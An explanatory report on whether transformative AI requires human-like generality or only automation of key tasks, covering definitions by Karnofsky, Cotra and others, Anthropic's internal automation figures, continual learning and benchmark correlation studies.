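# Does transformative AI require human-like generality, or only the automation of key tasks?

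## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers disagree about what kind of AI could have such effects. Some expect them only from AI with human-like generality, meaning AI that is broadly competent and learns new tasks as people do, quickly, from little practice, on the job and in the physical world. Others expect them sooner, from machines that lack most of those traits but do certain valuable tasks very well. The answer affects when large economic changes might arrive and which kinds of AI people concerned about the risks should study.

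As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines that reached production, and Anthropic concedes that this measures quantity over quality. Its engineers still direct and review the work. A new recruit would write far less code in the first week. After six months, though, the recruit would know the codebase, the colleagues and the customers, while the model behind Claude would have the same internal settings as on its first day unless Anthropic had trained a new version. Even so, junior people make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires, although technical hiring as a whole is still growing, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

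Observers draw opposite conclusions from such machines. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stopped, companies would automate white-collar tasks within five years because the tasks are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. Patel (2025) disagreed, based on more than a hundred hours spent building small tools for his own show. He had language models rewrite automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and help draft essays, and he rated them five out of ten. A model improved when he corrected it, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended, so he kept hiring a human. He guessed that if progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Stronger models have since replaced the ones he tried, so his rating is out of date, but higher scores alone do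 not answer his objection about how the models learn.

### How developers make a language-model system

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the actual next token. To predict human writing well, the network has to learn much of what the writers knew, from grammar to the layout of a computer program. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes attributes the power of language models almost entirely to this imitation of human text.

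The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers used human ratings to turn text predictors into chatbots. Later they trained models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, rewarding them for solving mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that, by the end of 2025, was building practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel reads this as a sign of weakness, because people do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might need. He accepts that training a model once to use common tools is efficient, since no copy has to learn them again.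 But he argues that most jobs also require skills specific to one company, which nobody can train in advance.

A trained model only produces text, so developers connect it to tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a request to search the web or change a file. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In this report, an agent is a model that works in such a loop towards a goal, choosing each step in the light of the last result. Some people reserve the word for more capable systems. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, means something close to an employee or an intern, which Willison (2025) notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* is different from Willison's own preferred definition. Karpathy is referring to these more capable agents when he forecasts that useful agents will take a decade.

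A language-model system consists of a language model, its further training, its tools and the software around it. The whole system is the right thing to judge, because much of its usefulness comes from the parts added to the model. Anthropic's staff, for example, at first copied short snippets of code from a chat window. Code merged per engineer had been flat for four years but began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself.

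The weights normally stay fixed while people use the system. The model's context window, the text it can read at once, holds the information from a session, and some systems compress a long session into a summary to save space. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. Continual learning, in which a model keeps the skills and knowledge it gains during use, would remove this limit.

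### Paradigms and brain-like AGI

A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a basic design and way of learning, but how broad a family is depends on where one draws the line. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the history of the field as a family tree, starting with neural networks in the 1950s. Modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, followed around 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Chatbots trained on human feedback came in 2022 and written-out reasoning in 2024. A "new paradigm" might therefore be closely related to current chatbots or share little with them beyond neural networks.

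People who say that language models cannot become artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly a human's range of cognitive abilities, usually think AI research went wrong with the transformer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may still come from deep learning, but not from language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to come from deep learning combined with something else.

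Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI, has in mind a more specific alternative called brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI built on learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. The definition applies whether researchers reverse-engineer these algorithms or discover them independently. It describes how the machine learns and does not imply that the machine would share human motives. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, because the system would develop its understanding from scratch, without first imitating human text. He also points to the deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one. He says a language model whose training data contained no grammatical language would never produce any.

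The human brain shows that some algorithm of this sort exists, but not how close anyone is to finding it. Byrnes stresses that nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, works. The existence of one route to general intelligence also does not rule out others. Byrnes separately states his belief that language models will never reach general intelligence, but he does not argue for it in that essay.

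### Tasks and jobs, automation and assistance

A job is a bundle of tasks, or units of work. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her recent work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel accepts this but argues that it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a human picks up each task while working. On this view, machines could master every task anyone names and still be unable to take over the job.

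The argument depends on how much it costs to train an AI for a small task. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's earlier essay, thought that simple fine-tuning (brief extra training on examples of the task) with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast chores, and that an AI could run the training itself. In his view, developers had just not turned this into an easy-to-use product. If such training becomes cheap and automatic, a job made of a hundred small tasks is a much weaker obstacle to automation.

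Automation means that a machine completes a task without a human, while assistance means that a human still does the task, but faster or better. One company can report plenty of both, as Anthropic's figures from late 2026 show. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's own September estimate, which sounds like automation. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says that AI agents in an Anthropic study spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

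In November, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR also found that the researchers used the models mainly as assistants. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust. If the estimate is roughly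 right, AI that only assists researchers can nearly double the pace of a research organisation.

### The argument in five premises

The case against the need for human-like generality runs as follows.

1. Whether an AI is transformative is a matter of its effects, however it works inside.
2. Those effects come from getting certain tasks done.
3. Language-model systems can do those tasks without human-like learning and without a body.
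4. The tasks left over for humans do not cancel the gains.
5. So it matters less than people think which paradigm reaches AGI first.

Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* forecast, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark accept most of this. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Clark expects AI research to be automated end to end. Patel rejects it because he thinks most valuable work requires learning on the job. Byrnes also rejects it, because he thinks language models are the wrong class of algorithm and the paradigm matters a great deal.

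Few people object to defining transformative AI by its effects. There is more disagreement about which tasks an AI would have to automate to have those effects. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, the writer Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive effects, even if it did not qualify as AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gives the example of a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. Karnofsky's list of tasks is shorter, so it is easier to believe that a machine could complete it without human-like learning. A program that could do most remote jobs would already be so broad that there would be little difference between automating key tasks and having generality.

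Most of the disagreement is over whether AI can manage without human-like learning. Greenblatt expects developers to make up for slow learning with far more data than any human sees, large amounts of computing power, and skills that one model learns once and thousands of copies then use. He thinks full automation of AI research will probably come before machines match the best humans at learning on the job. Kokotajlo, also replying to Patel, expects superhuman coding first, then faster research, which would in turn help produce flexible learning. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities could discover an algorithm that humans have failed to find for most of a century. The two sides therefore disagree about whether automated AI research or human-like learning will come first. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well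 as a human by 2032, and he expects enormous effects once it does.

Language-model systems may also acquire continual learning fairly soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that it is a major bottleneck. If Amodei and Douglas are right, language models could transform the economy even if Patel is correct that the work requires continual learning.

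Anthropic gives arguments in both directions about the tasks left to humans. If Claude never learns to judge which research problems are worth pursuing, people could spend most of their time on that judgement, which the company estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. Each person would then direct far more research than before. But the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

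The weakest step in the argument is the one to its conclusion about paradigms. The first four premises, if true, show that transformation need not wait for a new kind of AI, but not what a new kind would do once it arrived. Byrnes could accept all four and still care which paradigm reaches AGI first, since he expects the next one to be far more capable, to need far less computing power and to be harder to make safe. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a different reason to put less weight on the question. Based on the nine years since the transformer, it estimates the chance of an equally important advance within three years at about one in four. That is a reason to doubt that the need for a new paradigm would delay AGI by much, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting machine would be more dangerous than a language model.

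## What makes an AI transformative

The comparison of transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from a definition Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* quotes the definition at length. Because the comparison alone can't be used to identify in advance which machines would qualify, Karnofsky added three descriptions that are more concrete and counted any AI that fits at least one as transformative.

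The research description covers AI that could, without help from human scientists, do all the work needed to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. (Karnofsky noted that the scientists might still be worth keeping, since people and AI together could be faster.) The labour description covers AI that could, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of its wages. This is the only description that requires anything close to human breadth. The last description covers technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

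In 2021 Karnofsky named his narrower target, AI that automates research, PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It has to cover essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and it may be one system or many. Developers might train one AI to write papers, others to critique blueprints or check papers for errors, and then "manager" AIs to assign the work, until together they cover everything in research that once required a human. None of these AIs would need to be a general mind. Karnofsky did expect some of them to pick up generic abilities, such as learning from a textbook, through huge amounts of trial and error. They might then learn a science about as efficiently as a person does. His account of how PASTA might arise therefore includes some human-like learning, although his definition does not require it.

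### Levels, growth rates and shares of tasks

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people used the word "transformative" for very different amounts of change. They treat any transformative change as practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated and well resourced. They distinguish three levels by how broad and extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and would probably raise productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's definition, so someone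 who calls AI "transformative" may mean a much smaller change than he did.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that even radical transformation is plausible without fully human-level intelligence, because many separate AI services could together do most economically relevant tasks. They also point out that past changes of that size seem to have come from clusters of technologies, since no single technology clearly caused one. AI is a method that yields such a cluster, from language processing to robotics.

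Some forecasters have tried to use economic growth to make the comparison with the industrial revolution exact. Under one such definition, software is transformative if it would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten, assuming that people used it wherever it was profitable. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. Because the definition only assumes this use, a system could meet it without anyone using it. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, notes a similar condition in the definition used by the research organisation Epoch AI, and warns that the date when someone develops such an AI is not the date when it transforms society.

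Other definitions depend on the share of tasks that AI can do. In the literature that Convergence Analysis reviewed, Ben Garfinkel proposes "near-complete automation" as the point at which AI would have revolutionised society, and survey researchers typically ask when AI will match humans at between 80% and 100% of tasks. Convergence Analysis uses "a large fraction" of current tasks. The fraction chosen largely determines whether transformative AI needs generality. A machine that does 100% of human tasks must be general, even if it learned them in an unusual way, whereas one that does 40% could leave out every physical task.

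### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, and called for clearer milestones. She also proposed her own there, based on how much output a sector would lose if all its human workers vanished.

Let *B* be a sector's output with both humans and machines, *M* its output with machines alone, and *H* its output with humans alone. Cotra's stages are then:

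- Adequacy: *M* > 0. The machines can just about run the sector by themselves.
- Parity: *M* > *H*. Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the humans.
- Supremacy: *M* > *B*. Removing the humans would raise output.

Farming has not reached adequacy, even though yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, making *H* less than a tenth of *B*. With no people, the machines would produce nothing, so *M* would be zero. Chess has reached supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner costs money and can at best accept the computer's choice on every move.

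Cotra applies the three stages to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She defines AI production as everything involved in making and running AI, including chip factories and power plants. She also has a separate threshold for full automation of AI research, which is met if the leading AI company's rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. In the same notation, this threshold is *M* > 0.75*B*, which she places somewhat beyond parity. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and warns that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

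Her dates are guesses. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI research would meet the 25% threshold by the end of the year. In the later post on the six milestones, she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and would not have been totally shocked if it had already happened. She thought parity might take another couple of years. Supremacy might then take less than one more year, because parity would in effect increase the number of AI researchers from thousands to millions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The post's own medians are later, early 2031 and late 2034, though its version of production parity also includes the ability to win wars.

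In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon of any AI model by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, meaning that a model would complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled human that long. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her January forecasts for software were much too conservative, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

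She expects the AIs developed after supremacy in AI research to learn new skills, including operating robots and running mines, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. On this path, AI without human-like learning could automate AI research, but AI that learns much more efficiently would take over the physical economy.

### An AI that can only work remotely

A hypothetical language-model system does all software and mathematics work remotely, as well and as cheaply as the people who do it now, but it cannot drive a car, nurse a patient or learn a new trade. Whether it counts as transformative depends on the definition.

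| Definition | Does it qualify? | What would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Almost certainly | Whether the change to the software industry is irreversible |
| Broadly transformative, like electricity | Perhaps | Whether productivity rises in most other sectors |
| Comparable to the industrial revolution | Open | How far cheap software and mathematics change the rest of the economy |
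| Tenfold growth | Open | How strongly the remaining human tasks limit output |
| Karnofsky's research description | Open | Whether software and mathematics alone can produce a revolutionary technology |
| Karnofsky's labour description | No | Already settled: most jobs and wages lie elsewhere |
| Near-complete automation | No | Already settled: it leaves out all physical work |
| PASTA | Not by itself | Whether other machines can run the experiments |
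| Parity in AI research | Probably | How much of the research is neither software nor mathematics |
| Adequacy in AI production | No | Already settled: it cannot build or repair anything |

The system would probably also qualify as an "Automated Coder". AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines this milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In the group's spring 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was mid-2028. But AI research involves more than writing code. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each one. Someone would have to go through a list like this to find out whether software and mathematics cover all the research.

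The definitions also differ on whether humans may help. PASTA must automate all the human activities involved, so a system that needed a laboratory technician to pipette samples on its instructions would not qualify. Karnofsky's broader comparison has no such requirement, so an AI that designed a revolutionary battery could still bring about the transition if people built and tested the battery. An inability to learn new trades matters less for the labour description, which covers only the jobs of 2016, than for growth over decades, during which new kinds of work appear and somebody would have to train a new system for each.

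### Objections to the definitions

The most common complaint is that definitions of transformative AI are vague. PASTA speeds up science, but its definition does not specify by how much, and automation that spread gradually through laboratories might leave growth much as it is today. One reader of Karnofsky's series also pointed out that the world economy roughly tripled in the 80 years from 1760 and grew about thirtyfold in the 80 years from 1940. By growth alone, the computer age has already outdone the industrial revolution, and existing software could be partly responsible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly answer this by arguing that the industrial revolution stands out because self-sustaining, accelerating growth began with it. That helps explain why historians single it out, but not how anyone would recognise the next such break while it was happening.

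A numerical definition avoids this problem but can miss what people care about. An economy that grew by only 1% a year for 150 years could come under the permanent control of AI systems without meeting a test based on a tenfold acceleration. Karnofsky accepted that the term was too vague to give to professional forecasters, but said he had not seen a better way to describe something he considered important. Some forecasts need a specific figure. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten "superforecasters" whether AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027.

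The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability marks a break in AI's impact. The first nuclear bomb was a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. A new AI model has economic effects only after companies build products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. Meanwhile, people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that searches the web and uses tools as it reasons. This version still could not learn new skills from experience without further training. They think it might meet some definitions of AGI yet fail badly at many real tasks.

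If they are right, people can identify transformative AI only in retrospect. Cotra's stages have some of the same difficulty, because no company will dismiss its whole research staff as a test, and she admits that it will be hard to tell when AI research first reaches adequacy. Convergence Analysis replies that new technologies now spread faster, and that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about AI agents that pursue their own goals. The point about agents assumes powerful general AI, and whether transformative AI requires it is the question in dispute. The argument from slow adoption is weaker for AI research than for the whole economy, because the companies that build the models are also among their first users, and Anthropic already uses Claude to write most of its code.

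### Whether the first premise is true by definition

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparing its effects with those of past revolutions. The first premise, that effects alone make an AI transformative, is therefore true by definition. Patel and Byrnes can accept it without changing their positions, because the definition leaves open whether an AI could have such effects without human-like learning.

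*A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* uses the term differently, for systems that can outperform humans in all forms of cognitive and physical labour. Under that usage, the first premise is false, and transformative AI needs human breadth by definition, though not necessarily human ways of learning. Karnofsky's own labour description also defines transformative AI by what it can do. He included it because he thought such abilities would probably be enough to cause a major economic transformation, but that prediction could be wrong.

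Once transformative AI is defined by its effects, the remaining disagreement is about the next three premises, which cover the tasks that matter, the machines that might do them, and the work left to people. Only evidence can settle these, as the example of the remote-only system shows. Even though its abilities are fully specified, several of the verdicts on it still depend on facts about the economy and about research.

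## What human-like generality means

People who call an intelligence general may mean that it can do many things, or that it can learn to do many things. In humans the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned something else instead. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) warns against drawing the same conclusion about machines, because developers can use built-in knowledge or training data to give a machine nearly any level of skill without making it better at learning. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

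Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe the difference as a matter of time scale. A young child can do much less than an adult but adapts quickly to new situations. Which seems more intelligent depends on whether we compare what they can do now, after a short period of learning, or eventually. Similarly, a deployed language model learns little that lasts, but the company behind it can add many skills over some months if it has enough data. The argument that AI could be transformative without human-like learning relies on this slower learning by the company.

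### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns what a system can do, so a system could meet it even if it had learned slowly and developers had trained it separately for each occupation. METR's *AGI*, a short overview, uses a similar working definition, under which an AGI could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert and without human help, even on complex projects that take months. Google DeepMind's five levels of AGI also rank performance, from matching unskilled people to outperforming all skilled people.

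Such definitions can still require human-like learning indirectly. Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 did not meet OpenAI's definition, giving the example that it could not run a vending machine at a profit. She thought AI agents did worse on long, open-ended projects because they lagged behind humans in some basic abilities, including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but if her explanation is right, a weakness in how a system learns also limits what it can do.

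In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human cognition, and weight them equally. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only four points out of ten for visual processing and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn and retain new information. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that these systems fail the definition because it requires a match across the whole range of abilities.

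Memory is only one of the ten abilities, so a system could score 90% without retaining anything it learned. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this "amnesia" would severely limit it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a range of averages that differ in how much strong scores can make up for weak ones. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so GPT-5's zero for memory would reduce its total to zero.

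Hendrycks and colleagues also criticise workarounds, such as giving a model an entire codebase to read because it can't remember one. They think workarounds create an illusion of general ability and fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. For automating a task, only the failure on long tasks matters, because a workaround that succeeds is as good as the missing ability. They don't present their score as a forecast of automation. They define "Recursive AI", which could conduct all AI research and development without people, separately from AGI, and say it could arrive before or after AGI.

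Legg and Hutter's definition combines doing with learning. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over all environments that a computer could simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The agent does not know in advance which environment it faces and loses reward while it finds out, so faster learners score higher. Nobody can calculate the full sum, so the formula describes an ideal rather than a usable test.

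Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks demand beyond that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal, but it is a poor measure when the system has to handle situations its creators did not plan for. One can therefore accept Chollet's definition and still think that automating key tasks would be transformative, provided developers can anticipate what those tasks involve.

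### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) rejects AGI as a goal for the field. It argues that humans are specialised in the skills their ancestors needed to survive, and are not general. For example, it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays chess much better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest player of all time. He only seems good at chess because people compare him with other people. Humans are still very useful, so an AI could also be groundbreaking without being general.

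Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This disagreement has little bearing on AI's economic effects, because most possible problems interest no one and existing jobs consist of tasks that people can do.

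The "No Free Lunch" theorem, on which the case for specialisation also relies, does not rule out a single system that is good at most human work. It shows that no learning algorithm beats any other when one averages over every possible problem. But that average gives equal weight to problems with no pattern to learn, and Chollet points out that the tasks of practical relevance in our universe do have patterns. AlphaFold, a program designed only to predict the shapes of proteins, is better evidence that specialisation works.

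Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Their paper therefore supports only part of the case against human-like generality. It gives reasons to think an AI could be very useful without a wide range of skills, but the main requirement for SAI is fast learning, which is what Patel finds missing. A system that did most of the world's programming but needed months of training for each new trade would be extremely useful but still far from SAI.

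They consider SAI easier to assess than AGI as OpenAI defines it, which would require tests on an ever-growing set of tasks. However, they don't define "utility", and someone would still have to choose the tasks used to measure learning speed.

They also doubt that language models are the way to get there, partly because of LeCun's argument that errors compound. If each token has probability *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and fixes the fault does not fit the second assumption.

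### How many dimensions intelligence has

The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence probably has many dimensions. If it had only a few, an AI that became superb at mathematics and code would also learn most other work much more easily. With many, developers would have to put a separate effort into each field, and even explosive progress in mathematics and code could take decades to spread through the economy.

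He compares AI development to a country that trains its students only in mathematics. Giving the best of them the most important jobs might work fairly well, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well too. A mathematics test can identify these good learners even if mathematics isn't what makes them good at other jobs. But the country could not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because demand for it is small and it does little to raise productivity in other professions.

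Hanson suspects that some people are smarter mostly because better brain hardware lets them apply a large inherited stock of specific methods faster and more reliably, rather than because they have a few general tricks for learning. If he is right, an AI with excellent hardware would still need to acquire the specific methods of each field. He also thinks AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and code because a program can check the results, and that it writes well because developers had huge amounts of human writing to train it on. He sees little effect on most other jobs so far, but this is weaker evidence, because companies can be slow to trust and adopt a machine that is already capable.

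The best evidence on the other side comes from benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. A single factor, a statistical summary of what the scores have in common, accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps did not form a separate factor. Zhu predicted the models' scores on each of these four from their average on the other eleven benchmarks. This explained 77% of the variation, and using three factors instead raised it to 81%.

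Other studies also found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but took this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranked models in 56 subjects. In many of them, including subjects in law, medicine and history, the ranking correlated above 0.98 with the general ranking, but in a smaller set of subjects it differed more. Two earlier studies described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

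These correlations do not show that skill in one field carries over to another. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives several reasons why they may be inflated. Later models tend to be better than early ones at every task, so a sample that spans several years will show a strong general factor. The models also learn from overlapping data, and their developers work to improve scores on the same benchmarks. If a school improved all its departments every year, its results in mathematics and history would rise together even if the mathematics lessons taught no history. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough to include no change.

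Krakauer also found that the first principal component, a similar summary of the scores, explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The drop might mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from just four models, and the equivalent figure in Zhu's larger and more recent sample is 79%.

A better test of Hanson's view would be to train a model heavily on mathematics and code alone, then measure how much practice it needed to learn unrelated work. None of these studies did that, but they do show that the way companies now develop models raises scores in many fields together. For the near future, this shared improvement may matter more than the number of dimensions, since companies already train their models on far more than mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence about work that no benchmark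 covers.

### The traits said to be missing

Comparing models with one another also cannot reveal a weakness they all share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so comparing them would show no difference there. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, which would make its position on any single scale misleading.

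Some of the missing traits concern a system's range of skills, and others concern how it learns. These gaps weaken the case for transformation without human-like generality only if a key task needs a skill the system lacks, or if the system learns poorly and developers cannot train the necessary skills in advance. Newer models have some ability in several of these areas. On the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for instance, Claude Opus 5 completed 42% of the work in a first trial and 48% in a second.

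| Trait said to be missing | Range of skill or way of learning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Way of learning | It concerns how much practice a skill takes, whatever the skill |
| Learning on the job, with lasting memory | Way of learning | Without it, experience from one session is lost in the next |
| Learning without imitating people | Way of learning | Byrnes expects this of brain-like AGI, which would develop its understanding from scratch |
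| An internal model of the world for planning | Mainly way of learning | LeCun and his co-authors want it because it helps a system adapt to new tasks with little or no practice |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | Both | Finding the solution is a skill, but the number of attempts reflects learning |
| Managing long, open-ended projects | Range of skill | Cotra traces the weakness partly to poor learning on the job |
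| Judging which research problems are worth pursuing | Range of skill | People may only acquire this judgement through years of experience |
| Recalling facts without inventing them | Range of skill | It concerns the use of knowledge the system already has |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Range of skill | Developers can test and train it like other skills |
| Physical work | Range of skill | Whether a system also needs a body in order to learn is a separate question |
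| Even performance across tasks | Range of skill | A system can have gaps however it acquired its strengths |

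## How tasks left to humans limit the gains

Machines without human-like generality will leave some work for people. The fourth premise of the argument is that this work does not cancel the gains. Many economists doubt this because a task that nobody can speed up, which they call a weak link, may hold back total output however much faster the others get. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI researchers to this idea.

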